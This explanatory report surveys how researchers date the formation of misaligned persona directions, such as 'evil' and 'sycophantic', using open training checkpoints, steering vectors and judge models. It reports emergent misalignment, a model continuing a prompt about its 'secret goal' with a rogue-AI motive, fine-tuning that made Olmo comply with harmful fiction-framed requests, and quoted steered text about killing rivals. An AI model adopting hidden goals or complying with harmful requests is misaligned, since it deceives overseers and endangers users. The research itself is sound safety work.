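# Dating misaligned persona directions with open training checkpoints

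## What persona directions are and which training runs can be inspected

A persona direction is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that is associated with a particular kind of character, such as a villain or a flatterer. A few developers publish copies of their models saved at many points in training. Researchers can use these copies to look for when such a pattern first appears, which they cannot do with only the finished model.

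Suppose engineers fine-tune a well-behaved chat model, which means they train it a little further, on one narrow task, writing computer code with security holes. The model learns the task, but it also starts to talk like a villain when people ask it about money or marriage, although the fine-tuning examples contained nothing on those subjects. The engineers may have accidentally taught it to talk this way during fine-tuning. Or the model may have learned it months earlier from web text, and fine-tuning only made it more likely to show.

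*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow bad task. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), which follows four traits through the training of two open models, mentions it as something that personas might explain. The rough idea is that insecure code, handed over without a warning, is the kind of thing a malicious person would write. Training on many such examples therefore strengthens the malicious character as a whole, which then appears in answers unrelated to code. This requires the character to exist before fine-tuning, so the explanation is also a hypothesis about when the character forms.

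Which training data developers should examine to prevent a misaligned persona depends on when the persona forms. If it forms during pretraining, they have to examine trillions of words of mostly web text, and auditing the model before chat training can reveal something about the later chat model. If it forms in the later stages, they can examine a much smaller set of example conversations.

### Personas, directions and the residual stream

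The term "persona" has no settled definition. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that researchers use it interchangeably with trait, role and character. Their working definition is a behavioural disposition of the model, and they specify each persona with a plain-language description and a rubric that a second model uses to score answers. Their *evil* persona actively seeks to harm or manipulate people. For example, when asked about a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, it advises taking the money and returning the wallet empty. The other three personas are *sycophantic* (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), *impolite* and *humorous*. The study does not include a "deceiver" or "rogue AI" persona, and a date for *evil* does not necessarily apply to either.

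The direction is a more exact notion. All the models here are transformers, networks that cut text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. Every token carries a list of numbers with it. Each layer reads the list, computes something and adds its result back in. This list is the residual stream. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open Swiss model that Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe, the list is 4,096 numbers long and passes through 32 layers. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.)

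One can treat such a list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is one way of shifting all the numbers together. A persona direction, or persona vector, is the direction that separates text in a given character from text in the opposite character. To find it, researchers have the model write both kinds of text, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. To check it, they add the direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, and see whether the answers become, for example, more evil.

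A direction belongs to one layer of one model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of models for studying training. The smallest has a residual stream of only 512 numbers, so its directions can't be compared directly with those of Apertus, whose residual stream is longer. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect two networks that started from different random numbers to use the same coordinates. Snapshots from a single run are easier to compare because each develops from the previous one through small changes. A researcher can take a direction from an early snapshot and test whether it still steers a late one, a procedure known as transfer. Dating therefore requires a series of snapshots from one run rather than a collection of unrelated models of different ages.

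### The stages of training

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. What researchers can learn from one depends on the training stage it comes from.

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For these models, pretraining takes 90 to 95 per cent of the computation that goes into the base model. The pretraining text contains about 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95 per cent of them from the web.

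*Mid-training* takes up the remaining 5 to 10 per cent. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from more selective text, made up of the better web documents, academic papers, encyclopedia articles and worked mathematics. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

*Post-training* turns the base model into that assistant. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, set out a recipe with three training steps, which Ai2 then carried over to its own base models:

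- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. The Tülu 3 set uses some 939,000 prompts, of which about 111,000 concern safety and requests that the model should decline.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred kind more likely.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model try tasks with checkable answers and rewards it only when the answer is correct. In Tülu 3 these are mathematics problems and exact instructions about form, so any change in a villain direction at this step would be a side effect.

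The line between base model and assistant is blurry because mid-training can expose a base model to a good deal of assistant-like text. The pool from which Walsh and colleagues drew their mid-training text contains 17 billion tokens of instruction data (tasks with answers). For the successor model, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) went further in *Olmo 3* and deliberately added instruction data and step-by-step reasoning to mid-training to prepare the model for later training. If a direction were missing at the end of pretraining but present in such a base model, ordinary web text would be a poor explanation for it, even though the model had not yet had any post-training.

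### Five open runs

Most downloadable models are of little use for dating persona directions because their developers release only the final weights. Walsh and colleagues contrast this practice with the "fully open" approach of also publishing data, code and recipes. The table lists four families that come with pretraining checkpoints, and Tülu 3, which has checkpoints for post-training only. Model sizes are in parameters and training lengths are in tokens, with "B" for billion and "T" for trillion.

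| Run | Sizes | Pretraining checkpoints | Later stages | What it can date | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, from 70 million to 12B, each in two copies | 154 per model over 300B tokens; every 2.1B tokens, with ten extra in the first 512 steps | None | Onset within pretraining, in small and mid-sized models | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | Thousands of checkpoints across the release; 3.9T to 6.06T tokens of pretraining | Mid-training, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Onset in pretraining; changes in mid-training and post-training | Walsh and colleagues |
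| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | All intermediate checkpoints; about every 4B tokens for the 7B model, over up to 5.9T | Mid-training, long-context extension, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Onset in pretraining; changes at each later stage separately | Ettinger and colleagues; spacing from Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | About every 210B tokens for the 8B model, over 15T | Long-context extension, SFT, preference alignment | Onset after the first 210B tokens; base model against assistant | Hernández-Cano and colleagues; spacing from Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
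| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | None; only the finished Llama 3.1 base models | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Changes after pretraining only | Lambert and colleagues |

Pythia shows the start of training in the most detail. Biderman and colleagues saved each model before training, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the first eleven checkpoints span roughly the first billion tokens. Models of every size were trained on their data in the same order, and a published tool reconstructs exactly which text a model received between any two checkpoints. In principle, a researcher who finds that a direction appeared between two checkpoints can read the text the model was trained on in that interval.

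The Pythia suite has also grown. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how the models learn to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, describes sizes from 14 million parameters upwards and nine further training runs from different random starting points. Repeated runs would show whether an onset date comes from the data or from the random starting point. Repeating runs is hard at larger scale. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32B reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at a cost of about $2.75 million. However, Pythia's training stops at 300 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the Olmo 3 figure, and the suite has no assistant version. It can help to date when a villain persona appears in a text predictor, but it can't show what happens to that persona in a chatbot.

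Olmo 3's checkpoints cover the whole course of training. After pretraining, the models go through 100 billion tokens of mid-training and then a short stage on long documents, with 50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B. Ai2 trained two kinds of assistant from the base model: *Think*, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Instruct*, which answers directly. The model page for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* lists separate checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. A third branch, *RL-Zero*, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It could serve as a useful control, since SFT and DPO cannot have caused any change in a persona direction there.

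The training data are also open, so researchers who have dated a change can look for its cause. Ai2 (2026) describes a case in which preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when they were framed as fiction. Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced part of the change to individual training pairs in which the preferred answer went along with such a request and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire traced behaviour and did not date a persona direction, but the same checkpoints and data would also make that possible.

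Weight averaging complicates dating near the end of base training. For the OLMo 2 7B model, Walsh and colleagues ran mid-training three times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights. For the larger models, they averaged four runs. The final base model therefore does not lie on any single training path. If a direction looks different in that model, the averaging may be the reason, so it would be worth checking the separate runs before attributing the change to the mid-training text.

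Apertus checkpoints are 210 billion tokens apart, about fifty times the gap in Olmo 3 7B, and the first available one comes 1.4 per cent of the way through training. If a direction is already present in that checkpoint, we can conclude only that it formed within the first 210 billion tokens. Apertus is useful because its training data is so different. The corpus covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is in languages other than English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also filtered it for toxic content, which is of some relevance to a search for misaligned personas. A result that holds in both Olmo 3 and Apertus is less likely to be an accident of one dataset.

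Tülu 3 needs the most care because it starts from Llama 3.1, a base model that Meta published without its pretraining checkpoints. Lambert and colleagues released the data, code and checkpoints only for the steps they carried out themselves. A researcher who finds a villain direction in the base model can therefore tell that it formed before post-training, but not whether it formed in pretraining or mid-training. If the direction is missing from the base model but present after SFT, the researcher can use the Tülu 3 checkpoints to date the change quite well.

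Its intermediate checkpoints also reveal changes that a comparison of only the base and final models would miss. On the developers' own safety benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end of training. A persona direction could rise and fall in the same way.

### Three positions on the date

Some researchers hold that chat models inherit their persona directions from pretraining. In this view, known as the persona selection model, a model must learn to imitate many kinds of people to predict human text well, and post-training then selects one of these personas as the assistant.

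Others emphasize post-training, which they say rebuilds the directions or gives them the role they play in a chat model. A base model may well have a direction for villainous text in general, but there is no assistant yet whose behavior that direction could change.

The two camps may also be dating different things, because the date depends on the test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, can extract a direction only once the model writes coherent text in the right character, and they accept that the direction may exist earlier.

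## How a persona direction is measured at one checkpoint and compared across many

The usual procedure for finding a persona direction comes from work on finished chat models by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. A researcher supplies a trait's name and description, and the pipeline generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The model answers both sets of prompts, and the persona vector is the difference in its activations between the two. Anthropic ran the pipeline on two open chat models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly to find vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

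Later papers that reuse the pipeline give more of the settings. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) contrasts two system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline." *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait and has a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, score the answers. Following Chen and colleagues, it keeps only answers that score at least 50 out of 100 on both the trait and coherence.

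Each token has its own activations, so the pipeline averages them over the whole answer. The reason given in *SYNC* (2026) is that a persona shows in a response as a whole, not in any single token. Subtracting one set's average from the other's cancels what the two sets of answers have in common, such as the topic. Any other consistent difference between the sets stays in the direction, for example if the evil answers are also shorter or use more violent words.

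### Adapting the procedure to base models

A base model has not learned to obey system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues rewrote the instruction as the start of a text. It opens with a description of a man called Alex. In one evil version he "operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", and in the opposite version he is devoted to other people's wellbeing. The question about the lost wallet becomes an unfinished sentence about what Alex would do if he found it. From there the procedure runs as follows:

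1. The model continues 20 such situations under five different pairs of descriptions, for up to 64 tokens each time.
2. GPT-4.1-mini scores every continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended character and, separately, for coherence.
3. The researchers discard continuations that do not exceed 50 on both scores.
4. For each continuation that is left, they average the residual stream at one layer over the generated tokens.
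5. They average these results within each set and subtract.

In symbols, the direction for trait $\tau$ at layer $l$ is

$$v_{\tau,l} = \bar h^{+}_{\tau,l} - \bar h^{-}_{\tau,l}$$

where $\bar h^{+}$ is the mean activation for the evil continuations and $\bar h^{-}$ the mean for the harmless ones. The layer is 16 or 20, depending on the trait, and stays the same across checkpoints.

### Steering and the trait-expression delta

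To check the direction, the researchers add it to the activations while the model writes:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + c\,\mu_l\,\frac{v_{\tau,l}}{\lVert v_{\tau,l}\rVert}$$

Dividing the vector by its length gives a direction of length 1. The factor $\mu_l$ is the average length (norm) of an activation at layer $l$ in the model that receives the push, taken over the last tokens of the extraction prompts. The coefficient $c$ sets the strength, so with $c = 0.5$ the push is half as long as a typical activation.

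The formula of Chen and colleagues does not include $\mu_l$. This works for one finished model, where a researcher can tune the strength by hand, but it causes a problem across checkpoints because the length of the activations changes during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that it varied widely in Olmo 3 7B, especially early in training. Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026), in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, examined 39 checkpoints of the same model and found that the length of the average activation spiked early and then shrank over a long period. A push of fixed length could therefore overwhelm one checkpoint and hardly affect another. The resulting curve would partly reflect the length of the activations, which is unrelated to personas.

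Rescaling still leaves some hand-tuning. On Apertus, $c = 0.5$ made the *evil* text incoherent at checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 0.2 for those checkpoints and 0.5 for later ones. When they steered the Apertus assistant with *evil* vectors from the base model, they lowered $c$ from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.3 for later source checkpoints. A step in those curves could come from the change in coefficient.

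The effect of steering is the trait-expression delta:

$$\Delta_\tau(M, M_r) = \tau_{\text{steered}}(M, v^{M_r}_{\tau,l}) - \tau_{\text{base}}(M)$$

Here $M$ is the model being steered and $M_r$ is the checkpoint that supplied the direction. Both terms are average judge scores on 20 new situations, with ten continuations per situation and no description of Alex's character. A delta of 10 means steering raised the average score by ten points out of 100.

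These averages are noisy. In a comparison of extraction methods on the finished Olmo 3 base model, steering raised the *evil* score by 11.2 points with a standard deviation of 26.5, so many continuations probably changed very little while a few became extremely evil. In the main results, the increase for the same model and trait was 16.5 points. A gap of five points between neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence of a real difference.

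The delta also doesn't discount incoherent text, so the coherence scores have to be checked alongside it. In one steered continuation, Alex recommends killing people as a way to influence them without their knowledge, and the text then drifts into a scene about a man just released from prison. The judge gave this continuation 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence.

### An invented example in two dimensions

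The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, and an early checkpoint generates two evil and two harmless continuations that pass the filter.

| Situation | Evil | Harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost wallet | (3, 7) | (0, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Business rival | (5, 5) | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Average | (4, 6) | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |

The persona vector is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the direction of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). If a typical activation has length 10 and $c$ is 0.5, the push is 5 units long. A token's activation at (8, −6) moves to (11, −2).

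At a later checkpoint, a typical activation might have length 40. The old push of (3, 4) would be only an eighth of that length. Rescaling makes the push 20 units long, or (12, 16).

Suppose also that extraction at the later checkpoint gives (8, 0). The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it is (3 × 8 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 8) = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Steering the later model with the early direction moves it 12 units along its own evil direction and 16 units at right angles to it. If the second number has no effect on the later layers, the early direction works at 60 per cent of full strength. The same push may ruin the text if the second number affects grammar.

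### Five tests of formation

Papers treat five kinds of result as signs that a direction has formed. They measure different things and can disagree at the same checkpoint.

Classification accuracy is the easiest measure to obtain. The researcher projects the activations for each text onto the direction, which in the example means adding 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second. The average evil text scores 7.2 and the average harmless one 2.2. Researchers usually summarize the results with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evil text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the test works at any checkpoint, including one saved before training.

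A high AUROC shows that the two kinds of text produce different activations, but the model may not use the difference. Pace and colleagues got high scores even from an untrained network, which they attribute to telltale words in the prompts. Their directions also separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, which is different from identifying a harmful character.

Steering at the same checkpoint shows that a direction has a causal effect on what the model writes. It can't show that this is the direction the model itself uses to produce the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why with a short piece of algebra. For a small push $v$, the change in the model's next-token scores is roughly $Jv$, where $J$ is a matrix that describes how those scores respond to the activations. If some other vector $v_0$ has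 no effect on the scores, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer the model identically. When such a $v_0$ exists, there are infinitely many vectors that do the same job.

Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct support this only in part. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector made a negligible difference to classifier scores for five traits, such as formality and politeness. But in a separate check, a perpendicular direction of matched length moved Qwen's next-token scores about as far as steering did. So the outputs were not identical, even if the classifiers rated them alike. The algebra also assumes a small push, and a push half the length of a typical activation may not be small. The argument is still a good reason not to treat a successful vector as the only evil direction.

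If transfer succeeds, the later network still responds to the early direction, which is stronger evidence of continuity than finding a separate vector that works at each checkpoint. Failure is harder to interpret. Venkatesh and Kurapath show that multiplying all the activations at a layer by an invertible matrix $A$ and undoing the change in the next layer's weights leaves the network's outputs the same. This turns the direction $v$ into $Av$, so the old vector may no longer work even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Training could cause a milder version of this, in which the persona survives but its coordinates shift.

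Cosine similarity with the final direction measures how far the direction still has to turn. The earliest vectors in the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues have a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees. That sounds like a poor match, but two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in size. The fair comparison is probably less flattering. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that Llama's activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, and random directions confined to 60 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.13. (They used just 200 prompts, which could not have revealed more than 200 dimensions.)

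Two vectors can have a low cosine and still have similar effects. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted *evil* from dialogues and from short stories, all at the final base checkpoint. The vectors from the three kinds of text had pairwise cosines below 0.5, yet each raised the *evil* score on the other kinds of text, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. The "final direction" therefore depends partly on the prompts, and a low cosine between vectors from two checkpoints is not enough to date a persona direction.

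The remaining test, behaviour when prompted, doesn't need a direction. The researcher describes an evil Alex and counts how often the model continues in character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define the pass rate as the share of continuations with a trait score of at least 50. It measures whether the model can play the part on request, which depends on writing skill as well as on personas. It also depends on the format of the prompt. When they compared the three formats, 72 per cent of the pairs from character descriptions passed the extraction filter, against 28 per cent for stories and 14 per cent for dialogues. The pass rate doesn't predict the strength of steering either, since vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates sometimes worked as well as those from later checkpoints.

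### Controls and judges

Any hard enough push might make a model sound unhinged, which the judge could mistake for evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this possibility at five Olmo 3 checkpoints for all four traits, with three random seeds for each control.

One control replaces the persona vector with a random direction, applied at the same layer and strength. The other shuffles the labels. For each pair of continuations, the researchers toss a coin to decide whether to swap "evil" and "harmless", then compute the difference of means as before. In the invented table, swapping one row gives differences of (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which average to zero. In real data the differences don't cancel exactly, and the researchers apply the remainder at the same strength as the persona vector. This control is stricter because the remainder comes from the same texts as the persona vector and is more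 likely to affect the model than a random direction.

The real vectors moved the scores three to ten times as far as the controls. Most of the controls for *sycophantic* made the model less sycophantic, so even there, disturbing the network does not explain the real vector's effect.

Neither control separates *evil* from a related trait, because a direction for hostile writing in general would also beat both. The *evil* and *impolite* vectors changed in parallel during pretraining, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the two may be intertwined. Steering with the *impolite* vector and scoring the result for evil would be a useful addition.

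Label shuffling also works for classifiers, but one shuffle is not enough. Pace and colleagues shuffled the labels 20 times and got an average AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, but at late checkpoints the individual runs varied a good deal, and some scored high by luck.

Statistical significance is also a weak safeguard. Steering the finished assistant with Olmo's earliest usable *evil* vector raised the score by 0.09 points out of 100, which nobody would notice when reading the answers, yet the p-value was below 0.001. The p-values for individual checkpoints are also not corrected for the number of tests, so a few of the marginal ones are likely false positives.

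The judge chooses the texts for extraction and later scores the steered output. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each of the four traits, the vectors from the two judges had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, so changing the judge that filters the texts hardly changed the direction.

The size of the effect depends on the judge much more. When the researchers extracted *evil* from dialogues and tested it on dialogues, steering raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by 18.8 points and DeepSeek's average score by 46.3 points, from 1.5 to 47.8. On average, the most effective extraction method was character descriptions according to GPT-4.1-mini's scores and dialogues according to DeepSeek's. Deltas from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable, and any onset date based on a fixed delta threshold will partly reflect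 the choice of judge.

Two human raters each agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, in about 91 per cent of cases. They saw only clear-cut pairs of texts, in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70. Their agreement shows that the judge can distinguish texts that differ strongly in a trait, but it provides little evidence about the judge's reliability near 50, where the filter determines which texts go into the vector. For both raters, agreement was lowest on *humorous*, at 87 and 86 per cent.

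### The fluency limit

The filter keeps nonsense out of the averages, but it also limits how early the method can find a direction. If a checkpoint can't yet write coherent text, no continuations pass, and there is nothing to average. The results are blank there because the researchers could not run the test, so a blank doesn't show that the direction was absent.

For *evil* in Olmo 3 7B, the first sampled checkpoint produced incoherent text, the second produced coherent text that wasn't evil enough, and the third yielded a vector. The direction may have formed between the second and the third, or it may have existed earlier in a network that could not yet express it. If the steering result at the onset checkpoint is not a false positive, the direction exists by that checkpoint. The onset dates are therefore upper bounds when counted in training tokens, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues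 describe them as lower bounds.

The limit also affects comparisons between traits. Writing a joke takes more skill than writing a threat, so *humorous* could have a later onset than *evil* even if both directions formed at the same time.

Running the same finished texts through every checkpoint and recording the activations avoids the problem, because the model never has to write. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) records activations from finished responses in this way, though only in a single model. Pace and colleagues used fixed requests at every checkpoint and so obtained a direction even at step 0, when the weights were random and the network could not have learned any notion of harm. They then used directions from different checkpoints to steer the finished assistant, which can write fluently. The earliest directions tended to make its answers nonsensical, and even after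 rescaling they did not reliably change how often it refused requests.

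## The case that pretraining forms the directions

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest account of the view that a chat model's characters come from pretraining. They don't claim the idea is new, but they name it and collect the evidence for it.

Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model will continue the story better if it has some representation of what each of them wants and knows, and the same is true of forum threads, speeches and novels. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns by predicting text personas, and they include fictional AIs among them. When they gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock motive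 of rogue AIs in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal.

Post-training then refines one character, which they call the Assistant. Formally, *the persona selection model* treats pretraining as the source of a probability distribution over characters that the Assistant might be. Each post-training example is evidence about which one it is. For a possible character $p$ and an example with input $x$ and answer $y$, Bayes' rule gives

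$$P(p \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p)$$

where $P(p)$ is the probability of the character before the example and $P(y \mid x, p)$ is how likely that character is to give the answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a malicious programmer and is otherwise an honest one. The malicious programmer writes insecure code half the time, and the honest one does so once in 100 tasks. One insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises the probability to about 5 per cent. A second example raises it to 71 per cent and a third to 99 per cent. This is how the theory explains emergent misalignment. A character with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero after any number of examples, so the malicious programmer must already have had some probability in the base model.

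Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to equate fine-tuning strictly with Bayesian updating, and they accept that post-training can teach new things, such as the syntax for calling tools. They also cite studies that found features specific to post-trained models, though these made up under 1 per cent of the features in one study. Features kept from pretraining may also be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to find them more often and overestimate how much post-training reuses existing features.

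### What the theory predicts for checkpoints

Much of the interpretability evidence in the essay compares a base model with its finished version. For example, Lu and colleagues found that the direction separating the Assistant from other characters already exists in base models. Such comparisons can show that a direction is older than post-training, but not how old it is. The theory has consequences that a series of checkpoints can test more closely:

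- Base checkpoints should have a direction for a trait such as *evil* before any assistant training.
- A vector from the base model should still steer the finished assistant.
- Post-training should mainly change how readily the trait shows, and should not build a new direction for it.

The theory fits an onset at 1 per cent of the pretraining run as well as one at 90 per cent. It would be hard to defend if a fluent base model could not be steered towards a trait until after SFT. It would also be hard to defend if an assistant had a strong *evil* vector of its own but steering it with its base model's *evil* vector had no effect.

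### Onset in Olmo 3 7B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for their four traits in 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. They chose ten of the checkpoints from the first 126 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of pretraining, because they expected most of the change to happen there.

Three of the traits yielded a vector at 12.6 billion tokens, which the paper gives as 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The table shows how far each vector raised the trait score of the checkpoint it came from. The published p-values are uncorrected, so the fourth column uses a stricter threshold, 0.05 divided by the number of checkpoints with a vector for that trait.

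| Trait | First vector (tokens) | Gain at that checkpoint | First gain that meets the stricter standard | Gain in the final base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6B | 9.7 | 29.4B | 16.5 |
| Impolite | 12.6B | 16.9 | 37.7B | 38.1 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6B | 12.1 | 41.9B (narrowly) | 16.2 |
| Humorous | 21.0B | 1.2 (not significant) | 2.97T | 5.3 |

*Evil* levels off very early. Its gain was 9.7 points at 12.6 billion tokens, 8.7 at the next checkpoint (not significant) and 20.4 at 29.4 billion. The gain then stayed between 10 and 20 points until the end, with no upward trend. It averaged 16.4, almost exactly the final value. A cautious date for *evil* is therefore half a per cent of the way through pretraining instead of 0.22 per cent. The difference hardly matters for a theory that only requires the direction to exist before post-training.

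*Impolite* also worked from the start but more than doubled in strength by the end. *Sycophantic* was erratic. Four of its first seven vectors had no significant effect, and the gain later jumped to 42.5 points at 415 billion tokens before falling to 13.6 at 3 trillion. *Humorous* hardly emerged in the base model, with gains that never exceeded 9 points. The researchers used a weaker push for it (0.3 of a typical activation's length, against 0.5 for the others), which explains some of the gap.

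These gains are well above those of the random and label-shuffled controls, but the texts show more clearly what an early direction does. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex, faced with business competitors, would produce things nobody else could. With the *evil* vector added, it wrote that Alex decided killing his competitors was the only way to get rid of them, and then killed them. The judge scored this text 89.5 out of 100 for evil and 61.6 for coherence. This is a selected example, and the average gain at this checkpoint was one of the few that were not statistically significant.

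The published examples for *sycophantic* are less convincing. In one, a manager asks Alex whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. The steered text drifts into a scene where Alex's clients smile at him and love him. The judge scored it 79.2 for sycophancy, but Alex doesn't flatter anyone. In the other example, somebody praises Alex. At this stage the vector may represent social approval in general, which would be simpler to learn than the character of a flatterer.

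Mid-training doesn't seem to create any of the four directions. During mid-training, the *impolite* gain rose from 32.0 to 42.2 points and the *evil* gain fell from 19.0 to 10.7. The *evil* gain recovered to 16.5 after the short stage on long documents. Changes this large also occur between neighbouring checkpoints earlier in the run, so they may well be noise.

The onset seems earlier as a percentage of training than as a token count. The first 12.6 billion tokens are around nine billion English words, or about 100,000 novels. They are a tiny share of Olmo 3's training only because Ai2 trained it on so much text, and they would be 4 per cent of a Pythia run.

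She, Li and colleagues (2025) found a far later date for emotions in another open model, CrystalCoder. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, they steered its checkpoints towards anger and saw no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the training steps, when the effect rose sharply. Well before that, the model could express anger when prompted. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which also gave weaker results.

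The methods differ in ways that could explain much of this gap. She et al. lightly fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogues before testing it. They took their directions from the last token of each prompt, whereas Moskvoretskii et al. averaged over the text the model generated. She et al. also used the same scaling factor at every checkpoint, without adjusting for the magnitude of the activations. An onset at 68 per cent of training would still fit the persona selection model, but it is a reason not to assume that steerable character traits always appear in the first per cent.

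### How similar the early and final vectors are

A vector can steer the checkpoint it came from and still differ from the finished base model's vector. In Olmo 3, the cosine similarity between a checkpoint's vector and the final one starts at about 0.3 and rises steadily. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints stay similar throughout, and the largest changes come early, so the direction appears to turn gradually.

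The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so in Olmo 3 7B a cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero. But random directions are too weak a baseline, because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. Even vectors for different traits tend to lie along these directions and so resemble each other.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) allows a more realistic comparison, with 500 vectors for different concepts in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. Cosines between random directions in that many dimensions would have a standard deviation of 0.014. Cosines between the concept vectors average 0.032 with a standard deviation of 0.281, the spread expected from random directions in only about 13 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 between two of these vectors would be about one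 standard deviation above the average, so it would not suggest that they stood for the same concept.

This comparison may be too harsh. The Gemma vectors come from single words, and the researchers subtracted a general baseline instead of a matched opposite, so the vectors may retain more of what the prompts have in common. A better test would use the persona vectors themselves. If the earliest *evil* vector has a cosine of 0.3 with both the final *evil* vector and the final *humorous* one, that similarity is little evidence of anything specific to evil.

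Another option is to remove the common directions before comparing. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, do this for a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant states. They find the ten directions along which 96 neutral passages vary most, put them in the rows of a matrix $U$, and subtract that part from the difference of means:

$$v = (I - U^{\mathsf T}U)(\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-})$$

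If two checkpoints' *evil* vectors still resembled each other after this step, the resemblance could not come from those ten directions.

The best evidence so far that the early directions are specific to their traits comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who plotted the vectors in two dimensions, preserving the distances between vectors as far as possible. From the first checkpoint on, the traits are separate in this plot. Each trait follows a coherent path, and its late checkpoints cluster together. Only *sycophantic* stays near its starting point.

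### What kind of evil the model writes

The researchers also examined whether the content of a trait changed while its direction turned. They had a language model label the *evil* continuations with four motives taken from the psychologist Roy Baumeister:

- instrumental evil, in which harm is a means to some end
- threatened egotism, in which someone attacks a person who has challenged them
- idealism, in which a moral cause justifies the harm
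- sadism, in which the harm itself gives pleasure

Threatened egotism and idealism were rare at every checkpoint. Sadism grew early in training in both Apertus and Olmo 3. So the trait that the researchers call *evil* at 12.6 billion tokens differs slightly from the one they find later, because it involves less enjoyment of cruelty.

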